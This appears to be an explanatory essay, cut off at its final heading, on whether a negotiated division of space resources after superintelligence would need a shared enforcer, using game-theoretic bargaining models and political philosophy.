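# Does a Division of Resources After Superintelligence Need a Shared Enforcer?

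## What it means to divide the future into shares

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including strategy and technology. Since the early 2000s, philosophers and AI researchers have discussed who should decide what happens to the world and the resources of space once such systems exist. One answer is to settle this beforehand with a partition, a division of resources into shares that each holder uses as it sees fit. Parties who disagree about religion or politics would not have to resolve their disagreement. But a share may be worth little unless some agent has the power to protect it, and that agent would need aims of its own.

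The proposal responds to the fear that a single actor will determine the future. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) describes scenarios in which the first superintelligent system, or whoever controls it, gains a large enough lead to do so. An actor who expects this has reason to hurry, so it will spend less on safety research, accept fewer delays for testing, and avoid control methods that slow its systems down. If it is losing, it has reason to do something worse. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (Neyman, 2025) gives the example of a country that starts a nuclear war because an enemy would otherwise gain a decisive advantage.

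A guaranteed share weakens both motives for racing, because the gap between winning and losing drives the race. That gap is widest when the winner gets everything. If each side gets half regardless of who finishes first, the gap in resources disappears, and a government that is two years behind loses no resources by staying there.

Dividing the future into shares only works if nothing a party does in the meantime can enlarge its share. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a long scenario from July 2026 that its forecasters offer as a recommendation, has the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of it, mentions in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the supporting material even covers the type of auction that would decide who gets how many galaxies. The scenario's planners worried that people who expect a division by bargaining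 power will spend the years of fastest AI progress trying to gain more of it. A critical reply, *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* (2026), argues that the scenario has the same problem. Its claims on space are tradable, so the rich can buy up other people's galaxies, and anyone who sees this coming will grab what they can now and fight any safety measure that might delay their gains. The objection seems right that tradable shares do much less to slow the race, but they still protect their holders from ending up with nothing.

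There is also a practical reason to divide early. *Space governance*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that delaying risky moves in space may take more international agreement than anyone can get. Deciding in advance how to allocate property and resolve disputes over it looks more promising.

### A say in everything, or a free hand in part

A leading developer that wants to reassure its rivals can offer them influence over what the superintelligence does everywhere, or resources to use as they choose.

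The best-known version of the first offer is coherent extrapolated volition. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a superintelligence should model living humans, rather than follow a list of moral principles from its programmers. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further in each other's company. It would then act where these extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement depends on how strong and settled the wishes are, as well as on how many people hold them. In Yudkowsky's sketch, a strong and settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity might block a weak and confused wish of 60 per cent, and preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. The procedure is only a starting point, since people's extrapolated wishes may include a wish to replace it. A party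 that trusts the procedure loses nothing if someone else runs it, which fits one of Yudkowsky's stated aims, to leave present-day humans no motive to fight over the machine's initial settings.

This is an example of a merged target: one full set of values, combined from all parties, that governs the use of all resources. Its drawback is that the parties have to put a lot of trust in how the values are merged. People with very different outlooks agree today that health and wealth are good, because both are useful for almost any purpose. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives reasons to expect this agreement to fade. Once everyone has plenty of both, people turn to what they value for its own sake, and technology lets them pursue it very precisely. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone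 who thinks people should get what they prefer will both vote to cure malaria. But if each had a galaxy to perfect, the first might fill it with undifferentiated bliss, in which hardly anyone has a preference left to satisfy. A party with modest weight in the merged target could therefore get a result that contains almost nothing it cares about. Forethought thinks partial agreement combined with trade and compromise is more likely to lead to a very good future than everyone converging on one view.

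In a partition, the parties have to agree only on where the boundaries run and what nobody may do across them. Each party can do as it likes inside its own boundary.

Yudkowsky considered something close to this, an AI that gives every individual their own wish. He rejected it as a starting point but was willing to accept separate shares as a final arrangement. He argued that a collective procedure can decide to split into separate shares, but separate shareholders have no procedure for rewriting the rules under which their shares interact, so the designers must get those rules permanently right on the first attempt. This objection is somewhat weaker if the shareholders are a few large blocs that can meet and amend their treaty, but the blocs would still need to agree on how to amend it.

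A shared enforcer is an agent, or a set of agents with the same rules, that all parties rely on to maintain the partition by enforcing its boundary rules. It must have a thin target, a short list of aims such as preventing attacks, arms build-ups and the taking of others' shares.

The most useful term for such an enforcer is "singleton", which is broader than "world government". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency's powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and controlling the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful friendly machine could qualify. Less obviously, a moral code could also qualify if it spread everywhere because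 its followers favoured one another and rewarded outsiders for joining. A government of all the Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

Bostrom also allowed for a machine that stays almost invisible in daily life, a "subtle enforcer" of a few background conditions under which people pursue whatever they like. An enforcer that could defeat every challenger and hold the borders between shares would therefore be a singleton, even if it didn't regulate what happens inside them. A superintelligence with a merged target and the same strength would be one too, because the term describes how power is arranged, whatever the power is for. Bostrom thought a singleton could solve some problems that a world of many independent powers perhaps could not. These include arms races and a race to colonise space that uses up much of what the racers are competing for, either of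 which would ruin a partition.

### How much there is, and who would want more

Bostrom and colleagues used an estimate that spacecraft that copy themselves could reach something like 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> stars if no other civilisation is in the way. They estimated that these stars could support around 10<sup>35</sup> biological human lives over the remaining life of the universe. Dividing the stars equally among eight billion people would give each person roughly 100 million to 10 billion stars.

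Most of what people want for themselves would take a negligible share of the resources available. Bostrom and colleagues calculated that to pay everyone alive $40,000 a year out of 5 per cent of world output, the economy of 2017 would have had to grow by a factor of 50 to 75. That is a lot by historical standards, but it is only about six doublings and would not require anyone to leave the planet. They call values resource-satiable when, beyond some level, more resources hardly help to fulfil them. Most people's desire for power over others seems to be similar. Nearly everyone would choose certain control over their own life over a one-in-ten chance of control over ten lives, although the expected number of lives is the same.

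Other aims have no such level. Someone who wants as many happy minds as possible to exist can use a thousandth galaxy just as well as the first.

The difference matters a great deal for whether a party will accept a share. Let the total be 1, and suppose that a party could fight for all of it, with a probability *p* of winning, and that the fighting would destroy a fraction *c*. The loser gets nothing. If *u*(*x*) is how much the party values holding an amount *x*, with *u*(0) = 0, then it prefers a secure share *s* to a fight when

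*u*(*s*) > *p* × *u*(1 − *c*).

Suppose a strong party has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of all resources. If its utility is proportional to its share, so that *u*(*x*) = *x*, fighting is worth 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 to it, and it will turn down an offer of half. Now suppose its aims are satiable, and a millionth of the total would give it half of its maximum satisfaction, as with *u*(*x*) = *x* / (*x* + 0.000001). This party should accept half unless it is more than 99.9999 per cent sure of victory. At 70 per cent odds it should also accept a hundredth, which would give it about 99.99 per cent of its maximum satisfaction.

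So it should be easy to persuade people with ordinary wants to accept shares. A strong party with boundless wants would be harder to persuade, and would at least hold out for a bigger share. It is less clear how many people will have ordinary wants once the technology changes. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* makes a good argument that even a person who simply wants to go on living might never have enough. Nobody needs a thousand mansions, but a galaxy ultimately supplies usable energy, which keeps minds running, and a thousand galaxies would run a mind for about a thousand times as long as one. However, many people may care much less about their billionth year than about their next one, and those people can be satisfied with a limited share.

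The size of the share matters very little to a satiable party. Bostrom and colleagues say it might hardly matter whether an extremely rich state gives the poor 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent, so long as it does not give zero. Similarly, a satiable party promised a share of the universe needs above all for that promise to be kept.

### Two blocs with half each

Suppose that two blocs of countries, A and B, are both close to building superintelligence, and that A is slightly ahead. They sign a treaty under which each will own half of all the resources reachable from Earth. Suppose too that engineers know how to make a superintelligence pursue the aims they give it. This is a large assumption, and if it is false, the treaty is pointless. *On owning galaxies*, a sceptical essay, treats talk of galactic property as a failure of imagination, because most goals a superintelligence might have would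 leave no humans to own anything. One reader replied that property rights are still a possible outcome and worth planning for, but conceded that nobody gets anything if the AI is misaligned.

In year 1, B's half consists of the territory B already had and a promise of part of the solar system. B must be able to count on A not to use its lead to disarm or overthrow it, and needs some way to check that A is not secretly preparing to. B must also be able to count on A to leave B's part of the solar system alone. No one owns those resources yet, and *How to make the future better* warns that a country or company able to grab them could increase its energy perhaps a billionfold and turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority.

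By year 100 no spacecraft can have travelled more than 100 light years, so nearly all of B's half is still empty and undefended. B needs to know that A has not launched probes towards it and that A, if its economy has grown faster, has not built an army that B cannot resist. Small differences in growth add up quickly. In Alexander's illustration, a country that grows by 150 per cent a year ends up nine times the size of one that grows by 100 per cent after ten years. B also needs A's new leaders to accept a bargain they did not make. Neyman imagines a treaty in 1700 that gave the other major powers parts of Canada and gave England the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. He thinks nobody should honour such a treaty today, because the powers of 1700 did not speak for later generations and did not know how much they were giving up. Later generations in A could object to B's half for the same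 reasons.

In year one million, settlers may have filled the Milky Way, but even a ship travelling at nearly the speed of light would still be on its way to Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. News travels no faster than light, so if one of A's colonies seizes a galaxy that belongs to B, neighbouring galaxies may take millions of years to find out and prepare a response, as Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out. B's descendants must therefore rely on the good conduct of strangers whose ancestors left A's territory before their records begin. They must also rely on every colony, including their own, not to set off a disaster that no border can stop. The worst candidate in that essay is false vacuum decay, a hypothetical event that would destroy all matter inside a bubble expanding at the speed of light, though it may be physically impossible.

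B might be able to secure all this by itself, with good defences or with AI systems that each bloc builds to keep its word. But it might not, because A may later gain by breaking a deal that both sides preferred to war when they signed it. The first question is whether the partition needs a shared enforcer. If it does, A and B must agree on what the enforcer should value, and the second question is whether a thin target is easier to agree on than a merged one. If it isn't, the blocs still have to settle the disagreement that dividing the universe was supposed to avoid.

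## Why a promised share may not hold without an enforcer

In *Leviathan* (1651), his book on the foundations of government, Thomas Hobbes argued that people cannot keep what they own unless some power protects it. He imagined people living without any power that all of them fear. They are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with the help of allies. Everyone therefore has some hope of getting what they want, and two people who want the same thing become enemies. Anyone who plants a field or builds a house should expect others to join forces and take it.

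Hobbes argued that fear gives people who cannot trust their neighbours good reason to strike first, and to go on subduing others until nobody left can endanger them. Some also enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Others would happily live within modest bounds, but Hobbes thought they could not survive for long by defence alone, because the conquerors would keep growing more powerful. One neighbour with unlimited aims may therefore undermine a partition by forcing even parties that would be satisfied with their shares to arm and expand.

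These people need not be fighting all the time. Hobbes compared war to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days. The tendency to fight is ruinous even when nobody is fighting, since nobody works for a harvest that others may take. Nobody owns anything in such a condition, and people have only what they can get, for as long as they can keep it. Promises hardly help, because "nothing is more easily broken than a man's word", and people keep their word out of fear of the consequences of breaking it. On this view, a treaty that promises B half of the universe gives B nothing until some power can enforce it.

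There are two reasons to be careful in applying Hobbes's argument to blocs of countries. First, Hobbes's people have a motive to accept a common power because they are nearly equal and none can be sure of winning. If A expects to defeat everyone else soon, it has much less to gain by submitting, so the argument is strongest early, while the outcome is still in doubt. Second, A and B look more like kings than like individuals. Hobbes conceded that kings, who have no one above them, point their weapons at one another but still keep their subjects in work, so the misery of lawless individuals does not follow.

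Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to advanced technology in November 2008, during a public debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He argued that if many agents can each physically attack any other, they will use a large part of their resources for defence and deterrence. Without a central system of property rights, he argued, they will also race to seize whatever is unclaimed, until most of them live for little else. He also feared that owners might torment captive minds inside their own territory. He concluded that any satisfactory future needs "certain stable global properties" that rule these outcomes out. A singleton could provide these properties, but Yudkowsky left room for other ways to do so, so his claim is weaker than saying that the world needs a ruler.

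But A and B both lose if they waste their resources on weapons and races. Two sensible parties should be able to see this and agree to stop, and it is not obvious why they would need a third party.

### Why sensible parties might fail to agree

Political scientists have studied the same puzzle for ordinary wars. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), pointed out that fighting destroys things, so there should always be some division that both sides prefer to a war. He gave two main reasons they may still fight. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to bluff about it. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which one side will later be able to gain by breaking a deal, so the deal fails even though both sides prefer it to fighting.

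Fearon's simplest example is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers a quiet life to a gunfight. Without an effective sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. The threat of punishment at the next meeting often keeps people cooperating, but it does not work here because the victim may not survive to carry it out.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, puts the problem into numbers, writing *p* for a party's chance of winning a war and *d* for the fraction of everything that the war destroys. For a party that values resources in proportion to their amount, the earlier test for accepting a share then becomes very simple. It keeps the peace if its share is at least

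*p*(1 − *d*).

If two blocs have even odds of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the resources, each needs a share of at least 0.45 to prefer the treaty to war. The treaty offers each of them half. Together, the two shares are 0.1 more than the blocs need, which is the amount the war would have destroyed.

The same is true of things that nobody can divide, such as a holy site. Powell notes that both sides would rather draw lots for it, with the same odds of winning as in a war, than fight. But this works only if the loser accepts the result.

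### When waiting is worse than fighting

The treaty is safe while A's chance of winning stays at *p*, but it may fail if that chance is about to rise to some higher number *q*.

Suppose that the resources yield benefits worth 1 in total in every period, for ever. The parties value a benefit that arrives one period later at *D* times the same benefit now, where the discount factor *D* is slightly less than 1. The whole stream of benefits is then worth 1/(1 − *D*). If B attacks at once, it wins what the war leaves with probability 1 − *p*, which is worth

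(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) / (1 − *D*).

If B waits, A can offer it at most everything there is in the first period, which is 1. From the second period on, A will fight unless it gets at least *q*(1 − *d*). A may promise today to take less, but B has no reason to believe it. The most B can expect from waiting is therefore

1 + *D*[1 − *q*(1 − *d*)] / (1 − *D*).

B attacks if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − *D* and collecting terms, this happens when

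(1 − *d*)(1 − *p* + *Dq*) > 1.

This is the same as Powell's condition for a preventive war, which he writes in terms of the size of the shift, *q* − *p*. Suppose *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.7 and *D* = 0.99. If war destroys a tenth, the left side is 0.9 × 1.193, or about 1.07, so B attacks. If war destroys a fifth, the left side is about 0.95, so a deal can hold.

When the parties are very patient, so that *D* is close to 1, war comes if the shift exceeds *d*/(1 − *d*). This threshold is about 0.11 if war destroys a tenth and 0.25 if it destroys a fifth, so a shift of 0.2 would lead to war in the first case but not in the second.

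B can have reason to go to war even if it never expects A to attack. Fearon says that in such cases the declining side goes to war because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Both sides know all the numbers, so the war does not depend on a misjudgment, and both would be better off with a deal they could enforce.

Powell's condition assumes that B makes the offers after the shift, which makes peace easier to sustain. A gets only what it could win by fighting, and B keeps everything the two sides save by avoiding war. In Fearon's version, the rising side, A, makes the demands, so B gets only what it could win by fighting, (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*). The table shows what B's options are worth under each arrangement when the whole stream of benefits is worth 100.

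| What happens | War destroys a tenth | War destroys a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| B attacks at once | 45.0 | 40.0 |
| B waits, and makes the offers later | 37.6 | 44.6 |
| B waits, and A makes the demands later | 27.7 | 24.8 |
| An enforcer guarantees B half | 50.0 | 50.0 |

If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, B should put off fighting only if it expects to bargain well later. That expectation seems optimistic if A will have far more capable AI by then. Even if peace holds, B gets less than the 50 per cent of the resources promised in the treaty. It ends up with 44 per cent if it makes the offers and 24 per cent if A makes the demands.

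An enforcer can also help A. If war would destroy a tenth of the resources, A can expect B to attack, which leaves A with an even chance of winning the remaining nine tenths, or 45 per cent on average. A should prefer a guaranteed half, even though this stops it from using its future strength. This seems to me the best argument for a shared enforcer, but it does not always apply. If war would destroy a fifth and B would rather wait than attack, A can expect about 55 per cent without an enforcer and will refuse one that limits it to half. It might still accept one that guarantees it 55 per cent.

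### How far the model can be trusted

The model is heavily simplified. In it, each bloc is a single mind that knows all the odds and values the second half of the universe as much as the first. The shift happens in one step and then stops. A cannot borrow against the future to give B more today, nobody else can step in, and the parties cannot change the shift itself.

Relaxing some of these assumptions makes war less likely. In a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell admits that his condition seems to need very large shifts in power, which may look suspicious. A state whose rival is growing stronger can usually offset some of the change by spending more on its own weapons.

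A party that waits gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which Powell treats as a kind of shift in power. If war destroys a tenth of the resources being divided, and striking first raises a side's chance of winning by more than about 11 percentage points compared with being struck first, then at least one side would do better by attacking under any division. Fearon doubts that many leaders have reasoned this way. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, he finds no sign that they thought one side would want to attack whatever the settlement.

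Worry about a rival's growth is easier to find in the historical record. German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia was growing too strong, and Fearon thinks this made them more willing to risk a general war. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Austria would have had to accept a bolder Russian policy once Russia was stronger, so the promise was not worth proposing. Fearon does not claim that this logic caused the war by itself, since the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. In a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, President Eisenhower wondered whether the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might oblige the United States to start a war at the best available moment, but the United States never did. The record suggests that shifts in power make leaders more willing to fight but are rarely their only reason for fighting.

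Superintelligence could produce a much larger shift in power than the growth of the Russian army. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (Delaney, 2025) applies Fearon's argument to it. Delaney thinks that a country that develops superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage, so that no one could constrain what it does. It could therefore break any promise it had made beforehand. He notes that rivals might be happy for another country to get there first if it could guarantee to share the proceeds and leave them alone, but they would have reason to attack because it cannot guarantee this.

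A decisive advantage also changes the result for parties with modest wants. A satiable B should not start a war if the alternative is ending up with 24 per cent of the universe. But if *q* is close to 1 and A makes the demands, B gets whatever A chooses to leave it, which may be nothing, so B is better off with an even chance in a war now. Even a tiny guaranteed share would keep B from attacking, but only if someone is able to guarantee it.

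How much a war would destroy matters as much as the size of the shift. From even odds, A's chance of winning can rise by at most 0.5. Even then, if B makes the offers, it has no reason to attack when a war would destroy more than a third of everything. Nuclear war could easily destroy that much. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, Fearon himself argues that advanced AI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability, the condition in which each side can devastate the other. If he is right, the case for an enforcer in the first years is considerably weaker. If superintelligence instead lets A disable B's weapons, it raises A's chance of winning and reduces the damage a war would do. Both changes make B more likely to attack before A gains that ability.

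### Guarding borders and limiting arms

The model suggests that an enforcer would have to make attacks less attractive, keep shifts in power small, and prevent any share from growing large enough to upset the balance.

An enforcer could deter attacks by policing borders. After the shift in the example, A will not be content with half if a war destroys a tenth of all resources. To deter A, the enforcer would have to fight on B's side and bring A's chance of victory below about 56 per cent, or threaten penalties that raise the losses from an attack to more than 29 per cent of all resources. An enforcer much stronger than A could easily do both. It could also make A's promises of future payments believable. That would also ease the problem in Powell's later chapter, where he mentions help from third parties.

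An enforcer might also save a good deal of the resources that each side would otherwise devote to defence. Powell describes a second route to war that needs no shift in power. Suppose that A and B must each use 6 per cent of all resources, in every period, to deter the other. If a war would destroy only 10 per cent, at least one of them will prefer to fight once and, if it wins, stop devoting resources to deterrence. This supports Yudkowsky's complaint about resources wasted on defence, and implies that the waste can itself become a reason for war. An enforcer that guards the border using less than 10 per cent would remove this reason to fight, provided that both sides trust it enough to disarm.

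Limits on arms keep *q* close to *p*. If war destroys a tenth, the limits must stop A's chance of winning from rising above roughly 61 per cent. It is less clear that such limits need an enforcer. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) shows that, in a model where both sides have complete information, shifts in power never lead to war if the parties can negotiate over the sources of their power. States create demilitarised zones and abandon weapons programmes for this reason. Fearon describes a related practice from the old European balance of power, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

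However, these remedies work less well the faster a party can undo them. If A has to rebuild an army over ten years, B will notice and can respond while the odds are still nearly even. But if A can secretly resume training an AI system and gain a decisive advantage within months, B again has only A's promise to rely on. So an enforcer, or at least an inspector with some power to act, seems most necessary where a violation would be fast or hard to detect. Whether each party's own AI systems could do this job is a separate question.

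### The race for what nobody owns yet

Most of what the treaty divides is uninhabited, so nobody is there to stop settlers who arrive early. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models what happens if nobody enforces claims to unsettled stars. It assumes that whoever reaches a star first keeps it, and that colonists build up an economy there before launching "seeds", craft that found new colonies further out.

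The colonists can start with any values, and some might prefer to stay at home and make art. But those who travel more slowly drop behind the frontier, and after enough generations the frontier contains only the descendants of those who did whatever was fastest. Hanson defines the limiting speed as the fastest the frontier can advance while each colony still leaves, on average, one surviving successor. If the leading colonies left more than one, some would give up the extra successors to go faster. In the long run, each colony at the front turns its star's resources into a great many seeds, and on average all but one are lost.

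This could happen even if territory were easy to defend, because the defences that protect the stars B has already settled would also protect anyone who reached the rest of B's half before B did. Political scientists and AI researchers call a situation where holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it defence dominance. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, explicitly assumes that even moderately developed colonies can beat off invaders with few resources, and the race still goes on.

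An enforcer would have to begin early. Hanson notes that later, richer expeditions can overtake rule-breakers only while the economy near Earth is still growing and innovating quickly. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998), he estimated that the cost of catching settlers who slip ahead of the wave of settlement rises roughly exponentially with their lead. Wei Dai replied on the list that the enforcers would have to be colonists in the same area, so the enforcer must travel with the first settlers rather than stay in the Solar System.

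It is uncertain how much would be lost without an enforcer. Hanson gave only a chance of at least 5 per cent that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants. *Space races*, a paper on how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, points out that his model has small distances between settlements and therefore many generations for selection to work on. If ships can make much longer journeys, there are few generations, and competition might favour other strategies. Hanson's model also leaves a lot of unused resources in large regions behind the frontier, so "burning" may sometimes be too strong a word. But even if settlers burn nothing, B can still lose its half to whoever arrives first, and they may not come from A.

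New territory can also bring power. In Fearon's example, Finland refused to hand over some tiny islands to the Soviet Union in 1939, partly because it feared Stalin would use them to demand more. There followed a war that both sides had wanted to avoid. In a partition, a bloc that takes unclaimed resources gains the means to take others later, so a ban on expansion partly serves the same purpose as arms limits.

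A could also grow far more powerful than B without leaving its own half, by developing it faster. To prevent this, an enforcer would have to limit what A does with its own resources, but the partition was meant to leave that decision to A. Powell's model suggests that the enforcer could allow A to grow gradually, as long as it prevents a sudden jump in A's power and remains stronger than A.

### From an enforcer to what it values

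If an enforcer can stop A, B and any alliance of their colonies, none of them can stop it. According to the argument, its behaviour therefore depends on its own aims, so the parties must agree on those aims.

Powell compares a peaceful settlement to binding arbitration, which saves both sides the cost of a court case. Two companies can accept an arbitrator whose politics they dislike because courts enforce the contract and can deal with an arbitrator who takes bribes. No court has power over the most powerful agent in the world, so if that agent doesn't want to keep the partition, the parties have no one to appeal to.

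The builders of an artificial enforcer need to agree on at least a minimal target for it, even if they never call that target a set of values. This applies even to a set of automatic devices that destroy any ship that crosses a border, which might seem to have no aims at all. Someone has to decide what counts as a crossing, and whether the devices should fire on a ship carrying refugees. Hobbes wrote that people can make no law until they have agreed on who shall make it. With a human sovereign, they might agree on the person and leave the laws for later. But the builders of an artificial enforcer have to give it some rules or goals, or a procedure for finding them, before they can rely on it.

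A party can accept the enforcer without sharing those values, as long as it prefers the enforcer to what it would get otherwise. Suppose that B expects a war now to give it 0.45 of the resources on average, and that an enforcer would give it half but might fail and leave it with nothing. If B values resources in proportion to their amount and war is its only alternative, it should accept a chance of failure of up to 10 per cent. A satiable B should accept up to about 50 per cent, because half the resources would satisfy it almost fully and it has only an even chance of surviving the war. B might therefore be right to agree to an enforcer whose aims it finds strange or even mildly objectionable.

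The argument also doesn't show that the aims must be acceptable to everyone, only to parties that could otherwise wreck the deal. Someone with no army and no AI has almost no chance of winning a war, so by the *p*(1 − *d*) test, a share of almost nothing is enough to keep them from starting one. A and B would need some other reason to protect the billions of people in that position, such as concern for them or fear of one day being in the same position.

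## The case that peace can hold without an enforcer

A and B would not have to agree on an enforcer's aims if their shares were safe without one. Attacks might fail too often to be worth trying, or trade might gain them more than conquest. Both sides might also hold back for fear of a disaster that would ruin them both. Each of these reasons for peace is stronger in some periods than in others, and none clearly holds for the whole time from the treaty to year one million.

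### A stand-off that lasts

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), the economist Jack Hirshleifer defined anarchy as any system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. He thought such a system could be orderly and stable, with each participant balancing the use of what it has against fighting to keep it or gain more. It can also break down into a hierarchy, with someone in charge, or into what he called "amorphy", in which nobody holds territory, as with fish feeding in the open sea.

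Hirshleifer concluded that anarchy lasts only if incomes stay above the minimum that participants need to survive and the returns to fighting diminish strongly.

The second condition needs a contest function, a formula that turns each side's fighting effort into its share of the resources. An earlier paper, Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares formulas based on the ratio of the two efforts with formulas based on the difference. In the ratio form, if A and B put efforts *F*<sub>A</sub> and *F*<sub>B</sub> into fighting, then

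A's share / B's share = (*F*<sub>A</sub> / *F*<sub>B</sub>)<sup>*m*</sup>.

The exponent *m* is the decisiveness parameter. A side that makes four times as much effort as its rival gets twice the rival's share if *m* is 0.5, and sixteen times the rival's share if *m* is 2.

Each side can use the resources it captures for more fighting, which limits how high *m* can be without one side taking everything. Suppose A starts with 60 per cent of all resources, and both sides always devote the same fraction of their resources to fighting. A's effort is then 1.5 times B's, so after one round the ratio of their shares is 1.5<sup>*m*</sup>. If *m* is 0.5, A's share falls to 55 per cent, then to 53, and eventually settles at half. If *m* is 2, A's share rises to 69 per cent, then 84, then 96, and approaches 100. A lead therefore shrinks when *m* is below 1 and grows when *m* is above 1.

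Even a stable stand-off can use up a large share of each bloc's resources. Suppose *m* is 2/3, the blocs are equally strong, and each uses for fighting the fraction of its resources that leaves it the most for other purposes in the long run, given what the other is doing. That fraction is *m*/(2 − *m*), or one half. If there are 100 units of resources, each bloc holds 50, uses 25 for fighting and has 25 left to live on. A bloc that needs 30 to survive can't live like this, even though *m* is below 1. The fraction rises with the number of blocs, and ten equal blocs would each use about 64 per cent of their resources for fighting. For two blocs to use only about 5 per cent, *m* has to be as low as 0.1.

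B also wants more from the treaty than survival. If A's weapons become twice as effective as B's while *m* stays at 2/3, the stand-off remains stable, but A gets about two thirds of the resources. B has to spend 57 per cent of its third on fighting and is left with 14 units instead of 25. Shares in a stand-off depend on strength, so both sides get the promised half only while they are equally strong.

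### How far distance protects

Whether *m* is low depends on technology and on how far apart the parties are. Distance gives a defender several advantages. An attacker has to accelerate everything it sends, and must also slow it down on arrival if it wants to take a star system rather than wreck it. The defender already has factories there and the whole energy output of its star. It can also scatter debris in the attacker's path. A milligram of dust that hits a ship travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light releases as much energy as about 130 tonnes of TNT.

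Beam weapons weaken with distance too, because light spreads out. An infrared laser beam from a mirror a kilometre wide would be tens of thousands of kilometres across by the time it reached the nearest star, and the attacker would be aiming at where its targets were four years earlier.

But the same physics helps an attacker who only wants to destroy. A one-kilogram projectile at 99 per cent of the speed of light carries as much energy as about 130 megatons of TNT, more than twice the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. Planets move predictably, so the attacker can aim years ahead. The light from the launch barely outruns the projectile, so a defender ten light years away would get only about five weeks' warning. Larger mirrors would also keep an attacker's laser beams narrower over long distances. An attacker who holds a thousand systems can concentrate their resources on one target,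 while the defender may have to guard all of its systems at once.

So distance seems to protect a holder well against conquest and less well against destruction. That still helps B, since A gains few resources by destroying B's planets. It helps less if A wants to remove a future threat or hates how B lives. B could spread its population over many moving habitats, which are harder to hit than planets, but it would have to give something up to do that too.

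Some attacks send only a message, which travels at the speed of light and needs no fuel to slow down. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a Foresight Institute paper, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue that a mathematical proof that a program is secure holds however intelligent the attacker is. Their best example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has such a proof and survived a simulated attack by a team of experts. If all important software were like this, a superintelligence would be no better than a human at breaking into it. They acknowledge that the proof assumes the hardware matches the formal model, which would be false if a chip manufacturer had built in a trap door. A message could also persuade people rather than hack their machines, although they doubt that people are gullible enough for this to work.

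The bigger difficulty is that A and B start on the same planet. Missiles can cross it in about half an hour, and B's distant territory is still empty. The balance of power may also be especially unstable at this stage. In the discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, one participant suggests that a country far behind the leading economic power on Earth could overtake it by starting to build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun. The leader would see this coming. Under Powell's condition for preventive war, it might do better to attack first. Defence dominance may therefore arrive only after the most dangerous period.

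### A law that everyone can accept

The blocs in the example use obedient AI systems. Other writers ask how people could live alongside AIs with their own aims. Their work is relevant here because they look for answers that don't depend on shared values.

Hanson argued in 2009 that people should care less about the values of future AIs and more about the law that governs dealings with them. He compared the question to being forced to leave your country and choose another. You would look for one that wanted your skills, had good things to buy and kept theft and violence under control, and you would hardly bother with surveys of what its inhabitants value.

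Hanson thought that once AIs are far more capable than people, the choice becomes more like deciding where to retire. People would have few skills to sell and would depend on the AIs respecting their property. But if the AIs kept peace with people through the same law they used among themselves, even a modest share of a vast economy could pay for a comfortable life. On this view, what the AIs want hardly matters, as long as they get it mainly through trade.

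Hanson's proposal may be closer to a shared enforcer than it looks. The parties can have different values, but they must accept the same law, and it must forbid theft and violence. Such a law is very similar to a thin target. If AIs everywhere uphold it against anyone who breaks it, they are a set of agents with the same rules, which is one form a shared enforcer can take. Hanson's version spreads enforcement among many agents so that nobody has to trust a single one, but the parties must still agree on what the law says.

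*On owning galaxies* questions whether a peace among AIs would include people. AIs might respect one another's property because this often serves them better than war, which is also why countries observe international law. But the essay argues that this would give them no interest in respecting ours. People use contracts, dogs mark trees, and AIs would have their own system. A defender of Hanson could reply that if one AI robbed people, other AIs would fear being robbed next. It is not clear that they would, since human property law has survived without recognising dogs' claims to trees.

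The essay adds that even a superintelligence that respected contracts could probably find a legal way to make people sign away their property. A shared law therefore protects B best while B is roughly A's equal. If B falls far behind, A and other strong parties could keep the law among themselves and exclude B from its protection.

### Making peace worth more than war

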